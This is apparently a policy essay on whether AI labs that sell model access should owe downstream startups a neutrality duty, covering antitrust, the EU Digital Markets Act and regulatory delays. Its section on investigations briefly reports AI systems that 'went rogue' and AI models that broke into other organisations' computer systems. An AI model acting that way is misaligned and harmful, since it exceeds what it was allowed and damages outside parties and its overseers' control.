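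Shortages of computing power are harder to deal with. Some evidence suggests that companies favour their partners in a shortage. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission finding that a large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for its best chips to serve an AI developer it had partnered with. But it isn't obvious what equal treatment would mean. If a lab could meet only 80% of demand, it could cut everyone's use by a fifth, honour its oldest contracts first, or sell capacity to the highest bidder. All three rules sound neutral, but the last would be much worse for Halden than for a bank. Labs might also build fewer data centres if they had to share them with competitors, though this is less of a worry if the API price covers the cost.

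Labs also need to refuse some customers for safety reasons. The draft lets them protect against malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity and respond to security incidents, and it doesn't require them to serve companies under sanctions. These exceptions clearly allow a lab to refuse a hacker, but it is less clear whether they allow a lab to offer a model only to approved partners because the model could be dangerous if misused. The lab would probably argue that Halden's situation differs from that of a bank it has vetted. A court could judge that argument more easily if the lab had published its vetting criteria beforehand.

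Finally, regulation may be premature. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) calls the usual warning about a handful of dominant AI firms "mostly wrong". Falling prices and frequent changes in the lead give this view some support. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a market can have a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its position for a few months before another takes over. That is possible, but prices show little sign of it so far, since Anthropic cut its prices while it led the API market. The case for the duty is stronger on access than on prices, because a startup could fail within months of losing its supplier, even in a competitive market.

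### What current law can do

US monopolisation law would probably not help Halden. Apple was not found to be a monopolist, even though its market share was about as large as Anthropic's share of API spending and its profits were far higher. Besanson cites *Trinko* as an example of the courts' reluctance to make companies deal with their rivals. In that 2004 case, the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust claim that Verizon had given competing phone companies poor access to its network. A complaint from Halden about slow service would be very similar.

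Merger law can stop a purchase before anyone has a monopoly, but a lab can enter Halden's market without buying a company. Companies can also avoid a merger review by hiring a startup's staff. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders after OpenAI's deal for the startup collapsed. Ramzanali and Rajan say such deals are designed to evade scrutiny.

*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, and that the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating the chip designer Arm. The Hugging Face deal could affect Halden's supply of open models. The European Union would not normally review it, because at least two of the companies in a merger must each have more than €250 million in EU sales, and Hugging Face's total sales are only $150 million a year.

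Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to pass a neutrality law. The Federal Trade Commission could try to write a rule under its existing powers, but they expect companies to challenge it in court. States might be able to act alone, as California did on net neutrality in 2018. Labs could also promise to be neutral, though they have little reason to without pressure.

The EU's Digital Markets Act already bans some self-preferencing, but only in listed categories of service. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, notes that a standalone AI application that fits none of these categories falls outside the law, however important it becomes.

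The European Commission concluded in April 2026 that the Digital Markets Act didn't need revising. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe this as a decision not to extend the law to generative AI, and Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* agrees that the Commission won't add such services for now. But the Commission said it would consider whether some AI services are virtual assistants, which the law already covers. It had not designated any by mid-September, according to Constantin's *xAI dismisses its Apple claims* (2026). Designating ChatGPT as a virtual assistant could help Halden reach shopkeepers who use it, but wouldn't necessarily help Halden buy a model on fair terms.

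For now, European law may do more to protect OpenAI and Anthropic than to restrain them. In January the Commission began specifying how Google must let other AI services work with Android and share its search data. One question was whether AI chatbot companies could get the data, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. The Commission has also challenged Meta under ordinary competition law for keeping other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp. In these cases the labs, like Halden, need access to platforms that their competitors own.

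### Open cases, and the Federal Trade Commission's probe

No competition authority seems to have brought a case against OpenAI or Anthropic over how they treat companies that build on their models. Two private lawsuits concern other conduct. In one, Elon Musk's companies accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the smartphone and chatbot markets, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple in September, but Constantin reported that they kept those against OpenAI.

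The other lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). They think the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The antitrust exemption now before the Senate is meant to protect some agreements of this kind.

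The Federal Trade Commission enforces both competition and consumer protection law, and its 2026 investigation of the labs concerns consumer protection rather than antitrust. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the investigation as a response to incidents in which AI systems went rogue. In October the agency confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

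Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. An antitrust investigator would be more interested in market shares, contracts with rivals, and refusals to supply. But consumer protection law bars companies from misleading customers, so it might apply if a lab sold Halden a model and secretly made it worse. It would be much less useful against an openly announced price rise or refusal to supply.

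The European Commission also plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly in December, according to the Chinese news report *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (Yicai, 2026). The investigations would concern AI models that broke into other organisations' computer systems, rather than competition issues.

### What changed at Apple and Google

The remedies against Apple and Google took years to change the companies' rules, and their effect on market shares is much less clear.

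| Practice | Before | After | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's fee on US purchases through links in apps | Apple banned the links | Up to 27% from January 2024, then nothing from April 2025 | 3 years 5 months from Epic's lawsuit to the first change, 4 years 8 months to the second |
| Google's control over Android app stores in the US | Google discouraged rival stores | The Supreme Court refused to block an order to open Google Play in October 2025 | 5 years 2 months from Epic's lawsuit |
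| Google's exclusive search deals | They covered about half of US searches | A judge banned exclusivity in September 2025, and both sides appealed | 4 years 11 months from the government's lawsuit |
| App stores on iPhones in the EU | Only Apple's | Rival stores could open from March 2024 | 3 years 3 months from the proposed law |

Apple's first change would have saved Halden nothing. A small developer in the US presumably paid the lowest rate on links, 12%, or $6 of a $50 subscription. Processing the payment would have cost at least $1.50 more, bringing the total to at least $7.50, which is what Apple charged inside the app. Once Apple was barred from charging a commission on links, Halden would have saved $6 on each subscription, or up to $6,000 a month if all its customers used the links. But Apple may be able to charge some commission on links again after the appeals court's ruling. The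 order also left Apple free to charge 30% on purchases inside apps.

Epic's settlement with Google includes lower fees. Google is still allowed to pay Apple and others to make its search engine the default, as long as the deals aren't exclusive. It is too early to tell whether Judge Mehta's order will reduce Google's 89% share of US searches. If the share does fall, that may be because people are asking ChatGPT instead.

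The Epic Games Store, Aptoide and AltStore have opened on Apple's devices in Europe. The European Commission's *DMA Review* says smaller browsers and search engines such as DuckDuckGo and Ecosia gained users after phones began showing people a choice of browser and search engine. It mentions significant growth in France and Germany but gives no figures. For a small browser, significant growth could mean going from 0.5% to 1% of the market, which would have little effect on Google.

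The Commission is also judging its own law, so its favourable verdict deserves some caution. It does acknowledge complaints that gatekeepers have sidestepped their duties. By April 2026 it had opened seven investigations into possible violations, of which two had ended in fines and four were still open. Its best evidence of success is that companies can now do things Apple used to forbid, such as open a rival app store.

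### Acting before a market settles

These delays would be a serious problem in AI. An antitrust case that took five years and ended today would have begun in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact can't keep up with technology markets. Windsurf's dispute, which was over in six weeks, supports their argument. If Halden lost its supplier, it would need a temporary order within days, because it could easily run out of money before a trial.

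The Digital Markets Act was somewhat quicker than the lawsuits, but it still took more than three years, even though European regulators already had long experience with Apple and Google. Nobody knows which labs will matter in 2030, so a detailed law written now could protect companies from a lab that no longer has any power over them.

Given this uncertainty, regulators could start with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. Published service policies and regular speed tests would provide much of the missing evidence about discrimination, even if they never led to a case. Congress could pass the full duty at the same time but apply it only to labs that met conditions like Besanson's. Halden could then complain as soon as its lab met them, without waiting for a new law.

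Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The labs look vulnerable because they have promised to spend enormous sums on computing and still depend partly on investors. If investors stopped funding them, a lab with heavy losses might have to sell itself to a company with other income, such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon. Regulators would find it hard to object if the lab would otherwise close, and US merger law can allow a company to buy a failing competitor when there is no better buyer.

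Crashes can also help newcomers by leaving useful assets behind at low prices. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* doubts that an AI crash would spread the benefits as widely as past crashes did, but suggests that open-weight models could help newcomers in this way. Halden could keep running a downloaded model even if its developer had gone out of business. If Halden depended on a closed model, it would have to accept whatever terms the lab's new owner offered, unless a neutrality law was already in force.
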